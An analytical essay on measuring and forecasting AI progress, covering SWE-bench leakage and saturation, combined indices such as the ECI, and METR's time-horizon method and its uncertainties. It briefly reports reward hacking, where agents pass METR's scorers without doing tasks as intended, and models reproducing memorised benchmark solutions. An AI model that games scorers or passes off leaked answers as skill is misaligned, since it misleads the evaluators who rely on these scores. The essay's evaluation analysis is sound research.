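OpenAI also found that answers had leaked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the gain of the previous six months, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

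To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro.

The score then jumped to 93.9%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8% two months earlier. Extrapolating the previous six months' trend would have given about 83%, whether in percentage points or in logits. One reader, who had been converting these scores into time horizons, commented on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* that they had doubted 93.9% was even possible. They had never published the conversions because, without a known maximum,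 the results "could really be anything".

If OpenAI's count of faulty problems is right, Mythos Preview must have passed at least about 50 of them. It may have remembered the answers, or guessed what the tests required from each project's conventions. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too quick to call a problem nearly impossible. Anthropic argues that memorisation does not explain the improvement. *SWE-bench*, a summary of Anthropic's evidence, reports that the company had a Claude model estimate the probability that each solution was memorised, and added a rule-based check for copied text. This evidence makes it less likely that leaks explain the whole improvement, but an estimate by a related model is weaker evidence than a test whose answers were never public. The slowdown was a poor guide to the maximum, since a forecaster who had fitted a curve with a ceiling of 84% would have ruled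 out the next result.

The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, did not last long either. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken problems and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems are broken. Some of the faults raise scores, because weak tests let incomplete solutions pass. This helps explain how a score can exceed 70% on a test with so many broken problems.

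The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

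### How common is saturation?

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) covers 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them. Fifteen of the other 25 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and only two from before 2023. This pattern arises partly because the companies tend to replace a benchmark with a harder one once their models do well on it. An 80% threshold is also a loose definition of saturation, since scores on SWE-bench Verified had passed it before Mythos Preview gained another 13 points.

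*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of 60 text-based benchmarks, defines saturation by whether the best models can still be told apart. It divides the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, then converts the result into an index from 0 to 1, with values near 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were above 0.9.

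The count of 29 depends on a debatable way of calculating uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues calculated it as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of problems, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the analysis. A 500-problem test, for example, is assigned the uncertainty of one with about 22. If the best five models all score around 80% on such a test, it counts as highly saturated even when their scores span seven percentage points, a gap that 500 problems would normally be enough to detect. When the researchers used the full number of problems, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the same category. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so a test where the top models cluster at 40% counts as saturated too.

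Saturation was only weakly related to a benchmark's age. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more problems were less likely to be saturated. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Akhtar and colleagues also note that saturation can be good news if the test was sound and models have really mastered the task.

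Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. This leaves forecasters with a short record to extrapolate. When Epoch AI looked for changes in the pace of AI progress, the main limit on its analysis was the shortage of benchmarks covering a wide enough range of models.

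### New tests contain what current models fail

Benchmark designers want a new benchmark to last, so they choose problems that today's models cannot solve. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10% for the best models. Ofir Press, a creator of SWE-bench, suggests problems so hard that a model three times better would still score zero.

Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong makes its first score low by design, and can also make the score rise later without any progress. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, it will get about 300 right on its first attempt. Once the benchmark's creators discard those, its score on the remaining 700 is zero. If the same model takes the test again, it will score about 30%.

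The surviving questions also tend to be just too hard for current models, so a modest improvement lets them solve many at once. *General capability* points out that if each new benchmark covers a narrower range of difficulty than the last, scores will climb faster even when AI is improving at the same rate. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions published in early 2025, the best score rose from 13.4% at release to 44.7% by April 2026. This shows that models improved, but any difference between this slope and MMLU's would also reflect how each benchmark's questions were chosen.

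*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) tests knowledge about Taiwan, using questions chosen so that models available on 24 August 2026 would typically get them right between 47% and 75% of the time. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models tested had scored above that range, and the best reached 91.6%. Other models scored as low as 0%, so the test could still separate models, but it had stayed as hard for frontier models as intended for only a few weeks.

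If you choose questions because models fail them, you also pick up faulty ones, because a question with a wrong answer key looks very hard. More than half of the SWE-bench Verified problems that were difficult for o3 were flawed, a far higher share than Epoch's estimate for the whole test. Expert review is expensive, and on SWE-bench Verified it missed dozens of faults even with three reviewers per problem.

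Forecasters still need harder tests. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, a test can compare models only while their scores are in the middle of its range, and models improve too fast to stay there long. No analysis of MMLU scores, however careful, could have measured the progress of 2026. A new test can, and it can show that one model solves problems another cannot even if its questions were chosen selectively. But on a test as hard as Press suggests, forecasters would at first face the problem Erdil raised about tasks no model can do yet.

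Sarma and colleagues favour tests with new questions every month, which would limit leaks and keep the difficulty close to the limit of what the best models can do. But if the questions get harder as models get better, the score could stay at 50% for years while AI improves rapidly. The test would still be useful for ranking models, but its scores would no longer measure how fast AI was improving.

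## The case for combining many benchmarks into one index

To measure how fast AI improves over many years, a forecaster has to put results from easy old tests and hard new ones on the same scale. Statisticians call this linking. If some models have scores on both an old test and a new one, those scores show how much harder the new one is.

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats whole benchmarks as the questions. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

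score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. It is steep when a benchmark's problems are about equally hard, and shallow when they range from easy to very hard.

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a third model, released between them, has taken both. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

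| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken (predicted: 2%) | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | not taken (predicted: 98%) | 50% | 4 |

The middle model scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 2 units above that test, and 12% on the hard test, which puts it 2 units below that one. The hard test therefore has a difficulty of 4. The new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 4. This puts the old and new models 4 units apart, even though they were never tested on the same questions.

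This result depends on the assumed slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the middle model would be only 1 unit below it, and the new model's ability would be 3. Estimating slopes requires scores from many models on each test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible, which takes seconds. The abilities of the best models rise roughly in a straight line over time, even though the calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute and so doesn't force that pattern.

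The scale's zero and unit are both arbitrary. The paper fixes them with WinoGrande, a common-sense test. The ECI uses the same method but fixes its scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as "saturation-proof", because old tests can still separate old models while new tests separate new ones. This only works if someone keeps producing harder tests and enough models take them. The newest tests are the hardest to place on the scale, since few models do well on them, and the researchers think they have probably overestimated how difficult these tests are.

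### The forecast for October 2028

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Extending the trend of 0.55 units a year, which has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, gives about 4.4 by October 2028. The three-year gain is about three times the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Few readers could say what such a model would be able to do, so the researchers also convert ability into METR's time horizon:

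time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

They fitted this formula to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks explained a median of 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than using no predictor at all. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks captures something that most individual benchmarks miss.

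The formula gives a horizon of about 3 hours for GPT-5. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of ability, or about every four months on the current trend.

The paper's forecast of a 17-week horizon is easy to misread because it counts all 168 hours in each week. At an ability of 4.5, the formula gives about 2,800 hours, or about 70 working weeks of 40 hours. At 4.4, the ability given in the text, the horizon would be about 1,900 hours. An increase of 0.1 units, roughly two months of progress, raises the horizon by 45%.

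The choice of data matters even more. Including models from before 2023 lowered the trend to 0.42 units a year and the forecast to 3.8 units, which is about 210 hours by the same formula, or one-thirteenth of the main forecast. There are reasons to prefer the shorter record, since the early data are sparse and the longer trend would have underestimated recent progress by more than the main one did. Leaving out random sets of benchmarks gave slopes mostly between 0.43 and 0.64, a similar range. The upward trend does not depend on any one test, but small differences in its slope produce very large differences in the forecast in hours.

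Compute-based forecasts need an estimate of algorithmic progress, and the scale also provides a broader way to measure it. The researchers estimated how much ability rises with compute within a family of similarly trained models, then attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. But the estimate is based on three families of Meta's Llama models, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. That range includes both Cotra's old assumption and the much higher figure that replaced it.

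### The index in late 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The trend for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. All 13 reasoning models that set a record up to June 2026 lie within about 2 points of a straight line.

Extending that line to mid-November gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The actual record by then was 174, at the top of the interval. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) identifies the two models in its title as the index's leaders.

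One high score is weak evidence that the trend has steepened, partly because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can change the scores of old models. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an analysis by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, but 166 by 23 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Two points are equal to about seven weeks of progress on the current trend. Each score also has a margin of error. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June, runs from 159 to 166.

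When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the index rose 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, whose time horizons seemed so far apart on METR's chart, have ECI scores of 150 and 155. The 5-point gain between them came with somewhat more than one doubling of the time horizon.

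### Estimating human time from model results

METR measures task length by timing people, which becomes expensive as tasks get longer. To avoid most of that work, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, applied item response theory to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, estimating each task's difficulty from which models solved it. Across METR's 170 tasks, the logarithm of the recorded human time rose roughly linearly with difficulty, which explained 81% of its variation. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

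They could use that relationship to estimate how long a person would need for a task nobody had timed. They tested it on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from competitions that recorded how long the first successful humans took. About 92% of the estimates were between half and twice the real time. On SWE-bench Verified, where human reviewers had sorted problems into four broad time ranges, the median estimate rose from each range to the next. On both benchmarks, the method did better than asking GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro to estimate the time from a description.

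The Cybench check left out challenges that no model had solved, because their difficulty cannot be estimated reliably. Forecasters interested in month-long tasks will have the same problem. If every model fails a task, forecasters can tell from the results that it is hard, but not whether it would take a person a week or a year.

Liu and colleagues find that the time horizon of the best models doubles about every six months. They present this as independent support for METR's exponential trend, but their data include METR's tasks and their scale is set by METR's human times. The result does show that the trend holds when tasks from other benchmarks are added. The two sources agree less on how long the time horizon is. Liu and colleagues put the best models in their study at about 2 hours, while METR puts one of those models, Claude Opus 4.5, at just under 5. Their doubling time is also longer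 than the four months that the ECI implies.

### Is every point the same size?

Epoch describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also treats a steeper slope as a sign of faster progress. Critics object that the benchmark scores do not determine how much capability a point represents.

If the three models from the earlier example came out a year apart, their abilities of 0, 2 and 4 would look like steady progress. A critic could replace every ability and difficulty x with e^x and call the result "strength". With slopes of 1, a model's expected score is then its strength divided by the sum of its strength and the test's strength. The middle model's expected score on the hard test is 7.4 / (7.4 + 54.6), or 12%, the same as before.

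| Scale | Old | Middle | New | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Strength, e^ability | 1 | 7.4 | 54.6 | 6.4 | 47.2 |
| Square root of ability | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Progress is steady on the first scale, explosive on the second and slowing on the third. All three rank the models in the same order and, with the formula adjusted to match, predict the same scores, so no benchmark result could show which scale is right. The ECI and time horizon charts differ similarly. At one doubling of the time horizon per 5 ECI points, a steady gain of 14 points a year is a sevenfold yearly increase in hours.

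A change of scale can also create or remove a bend in a trend. Epoch AI found that ECI growth sped up by 90% in April 2024. On a scale where each point above about 137 counted as only 0.43 of a point, recent growth would shrink from 14 points a year to 6, the same as the non-reasoning trend. Fixing two models at 130 and 150 doesn't rule out such a scale, because the spacing of points between and beyond them can still vary.

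The spacing between models on a combined index depends partly on the curve assumed to relate ability to benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, but it also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data just as well. Rising from 50% to 73% takes about as much extra ability as rising from 88% to 95% on a logistic curve, but more than three times as much on the straight line. Using many benchmarks reduces this effect, since most models score in the middle of the range on at least some of them, but does not remove it.

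The mix of tests also changes over time. WinoGrande and other tests from 2019 measure common sense, while many newer ones measure mathematics and programming, where reasoning models are especially strong. If benchmark designers concentrate on what the newest models do well, the index can rise faster without models improving as much at other tasks.

Public reactions to new models are inconclusive. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units on the paper's scale and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1, yet many people found the later jump less impressive. The researchers suggest that people had grown used to the models released in between, or that the sparse early data are misleading.

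One reply to the critics is that the method can predict held-out scores. The researchers hid a tenth of the scores at a time and estimated them from the rest. The predictions explained about 86% of the variation, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This would be very unlikely if benchmarks had little in common. But the strength scale would give the same predictions, so the test supports the idea of a shared ability but doesn't measure the size of a point.

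Linking the index to an outside quantity is a better reply. Once ECI points correspond to hours of human work, a forecast has a unit that people understand and testers can check. This doesn't prove that every doubling of the hours is an equal step in ability, but a forecaster may not need that proof. They need a scale on which past trends have continued and a threshold they can observe. Epoch's website helps with the threshold by showing the expected score on each benchmark at any given ECI. The claim that AI progress itself has accelerated is harder to defend, because it depends directly on how much ability each point represents.

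### What a single number hides

When GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the ECI, it scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher on software engineering, at 167. All these scores use the same scale, so a mathematics score of 170 means the model did as well on mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 170. The gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores corresponds to about five months of progress. Someone forecasting the automation of programming would therefore see different results in the software index than in the general one.

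Such differences can persist across a company's models. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models scored higher on GeoBench than predicted. The paper cites an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second pattern in benchmark scores besides general ability, which Burnham called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

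When models are strong in different areas, their ranking depends on which benchmarks go into the index. Epoch ranked Gemini 3 Pro above Claude Opus 4.5, while Liu and colleagues ranked Opus 4.5 higher. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place on the ECI in October 2026, but Opus 5.5 led by 2 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which is built from other tests (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its weight in the ECI, even though the questions would be the same.

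A high average is also weak evidence that a model has every skill a job requires. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling at the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate that work. Hong repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

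## The case for task length

Unlike an ECI score, METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, a unit people already know. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, partly because single benchmarks saturate too fast to compare models years apart, such as GPT-2 (2019) and the reasoning model o1 (2024). Human working time can cover that range because tasks can take a person anywhere from a second to several days. The unit also makes it easy to name a threshold, such as a working month.

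METR's post of the same title (2025) gives a reason to expect length itself to make tasks hard for AI. Agents usually have the skills and knowledge for each step, but they struggle to string many steps together. If that is the main obstacle, a task's length should predict whether an AI can complete it, even when the task is new.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software, cybersecurity, machine-learning and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven were machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. The researchers wrote the other 66, which imitate single steps in a programmer's work and take 1 to 30 seconds, because models released before 2023 were too weak for the longer ones. They finished writing these short tasks before looking at any AI's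 attempts, to avoid choosing tasks by their results.

| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

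METR then hires people to do the tasks and times them. They are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, which gives less weight to unusually slow people than an ordinary average. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5.

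The AI agents then attempt the same tasks, now with six runs per task, and a program scores each result. METR's staff also look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

logit(p) = α − β × log₂(t)

The constant α is higher for more capable models, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the logit is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). The logit of 80% is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

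If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the model's odds of success by about 0.55.

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon here is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is also the typical ratio Kwa and colleagues found. The two numbers come from the same fitted curve, so they are not independent measurements. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the curve flattens and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

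The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means that the AI's average success rate on two-hour tasks is about 50%, but the rate varies widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again after it fails therefore often doesn't help.

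### The original trend

The first study covered 13 leading models from 2019 to 2025. The best at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a horizon of one working month and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. The 80% horizons followed a similar trend.

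An error that affects all models' horizons by the same factor would shift the forecast date without changing the growth rate. If every horizon were ten times too long, the forecast would need 3.3 more doublings, or about 23 months. This is a large part of the metric's appeal to forecasters, who can accept a rough value for any one model if the growth rate is right.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the trend depended on their choice of tasks. When they applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, using human reviewers' estimates of how long each problem takes, the length of tasks that models could complete again grew exponentially, but faster. One explanation is that the reviewers underestimated how long the easy problems would take someone new to the codebase.

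They also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks, and showed no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

The last test used real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix the same problems. The models' results agreed with their measured horizons only when the researchers used the contractors' times. A horizon of 50 minutes for a newcomer would correspond to about 3 to 10 minutes for a maintainer, so a company that wants to replace experienced staff needs a much higher threshold than one that would otherwise hire a freelancer.

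### New tasks, new slope

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the measurement, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of another 53. Many of the changes fixed confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which had a relatively small effect.

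| Model | Horizon, original version | Horizon, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Most of the new values lie within the old margins of error, but the values for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which makes the line steeper. Over the about 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the original values imply one doubling every 6.2 months, and the new ones imply one every 4.9 months.

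| Period | Doubling time, original version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Both versions therefore use the same values for these early models.

METR has no rigid rule for selecting tasks, so it thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new set better overall. The change of tasks affects a forecast less than the choice of period used to fit the trend. Opus 4.5's 320 minutes is five doublings short of a working month. Those doublings would take about 18 months at the post-2024 rate measured on the old tasks, 15 months at the post-2024 rate measured on the new ones, and 32 months at the rate for the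 whole record.

### Too few long tasks

Version 1.1 narrowed the 95% interval for Opus 4.5, lowering its upper end from 21 hours to 12. The interval for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was wide again, from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after joining METR, Cotra (2026) advises against taking the Opus 4.6 estimate of about 12 hours literally. Few of the tasks are that long, and for many of those the human time is estimated instead of measured.

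To find the length at which a model fails half the time, testers need tasks that it often fails. The set has 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. With so few failures, the results set a fairly good lower limit on the horizon but a very loose upper one. Percentage scores near 100% saturate in the same way, but saturation is harder to see on a scale of hours because the scale has no maximum.

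METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that the organisation needs much longer tasks, because most of the tasks behind the original results took contractors eight hours or less. It is hard to time people on tasks that long, and METR had human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1.

Cotra also points to agents that built a web browser or a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the measured horizon would have led one to expect. Much of the difference may be due to the projects' exceptionally clear specifications. The horizon may therefore understate what AI can do on long tasks when success is easy to check.

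In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. In version 1.1, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, but the tasks differ and the periods may too, so the longer figure is not evidence of a slowdown. Both doubling times are much shorter than the original seven months.

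The update also included tasks that a program cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

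Models made some progress on the first task. METR's staff rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But a forecaster cannot calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Anyone forecasting the automation of AI research therefore has a good trend for the parts of the job that a computer can check, but almost no trend for choosing what to work on.

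The gap between the two kinds of work plausibly comes from how models are trained. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so developers train their models heavily on the kind of task that METR can score automatically. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, made this point in a January 2026 note for METR on the metric's limits. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies build for training, which is hard.

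### How accurate are the human times?

Even for Opus 4.5, then estimated at just under five hours, Kwa did not know whether the true time horizon was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5. So it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

Part of the uncertainty in task length comes from the people being timed. Top engineers would finish faster than METR's contractors, which would shorten every horizon. Using the arithmetic mean of the times instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the tasks by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. But only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST tasks succeeded, and a failed attempt can still be informative, since someone who works for five hours without finishing has shown that the task can take longer than that.

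In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Kwa considers the slope of the long-run trend the paper's most important result, more important than the horizon of any particular model. The record covers so many doublings that errors at one end have a limited effect on the slope. Kwa gives the example of GPT-2, whose horizon could be 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. On a line drawn only through GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years apart, the horizon would double every 5.7 months if GPT-2's were 0.5 seconds and every 7.2 months if it were 3 seconds. Including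 more models in between would make the difference smaller.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned its stronger people to its harder tasks. If it had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. Tom Cunningham of METR raised a related concern about the long tasks that nobody has timed. If METR's estimates for them are too high, some of the apparent acceleration in 2025 comes from that error. This kind of bias would affect the recent trend, which gives the earliest forecasts, much more than the full record.

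### What the trend covers

Horizons vary widely outside software and research. When METR applied the method to other kinds of work, it found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

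METR found similar exponential trends in the other domains. If these continue, the gap in computer use amounts to a delay of three to four years (5.3 to 6.6 doublings at seven months each). A forecast for office work therefore needs a separate starting value, and preferably a separate growth rate, for each kind of work.

In some domains, task length is a poor predictor of AI success. For tasks that involve understanding videos, METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success. OpenAI found that the price paid for a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model could do it. Kwa doesn't know why. In such cases a fitted curve still gives a 50% point, but that point is little help in predicting which tasks the AI will complete.

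Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the conclusion many people draw from the chart, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. One reason for caution is that models do worse on messier tasks in METR's own results, and most paid work is messier than anything in METR's original set.

Kwa shares some of this caution and thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. But the original study's results partly answer the objection. AI performs worse on messy tasks, so it has further to go on them, but it has improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. If messiness made a task as hard as one ten times longer, forecasts for messy work would be 23 months later on the original trend, or 12 months later with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

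That answer depends on the penalty staying constant. Kwa and colleagues designed their experiments to detect large differences in trend, and did not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the full range of tasks in a software engineer's job. Even their messiest tasks were self-contained and automatically scored. The objection has since gained some support. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured inside AI companies are far shorter than those estimated from METR's trend.

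Some tasks are only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR cannot measure a horizon at that level. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Faulty tasks would also have to make up well under 1% of the total. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every 99% horizon would be zero.

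Horizons of months or years are hard even to define, which makes them less concrete as thresholds than they sound. Most projects that take people months involve other people, but METR's tasks in the first two versions were self-contained and included no exchanges with a human. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do three years' worth of human labour on a project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do so with no contact at all, and the data from those tasks cannot distinguish between the two.

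### Is every tenfold step equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026). They used the 228 tasks of version 1.1 and the results of 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, as in item response theory, and replaced METR's straight line between human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve.

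The curve is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's logarithmic chart shows both as the same tenfold step.

The flexible curve also predicted results better. Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to some groups of related tasks and tested it on others, and its average predictions beat those of a straight line on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new horizon estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the curve give almost the same predictions.

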